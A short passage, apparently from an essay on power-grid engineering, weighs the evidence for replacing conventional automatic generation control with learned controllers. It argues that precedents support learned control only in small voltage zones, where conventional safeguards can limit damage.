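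Sceptics would have to show that the unpredictability of learned models still matters when a conventional safeguard limits their actions. The clearest evidence would be a realistic case in which every action passes a well-designed filter and the grid still fails, but a conventional controller under the same filter would have kept it stable. Stalled projects are not enough evidence, because the damping controller appears to have stalled without containing a learned model.

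The staged path is a reasonable way to collect evidence, but the precedents do not show that a learned control will complete it. They support learned arming and learned control of small voltage zones, where a conventional scheme can limit the damage, more than they support a learned replacement for AGC. That replacement would act across the whole network to improve on a control that already works.
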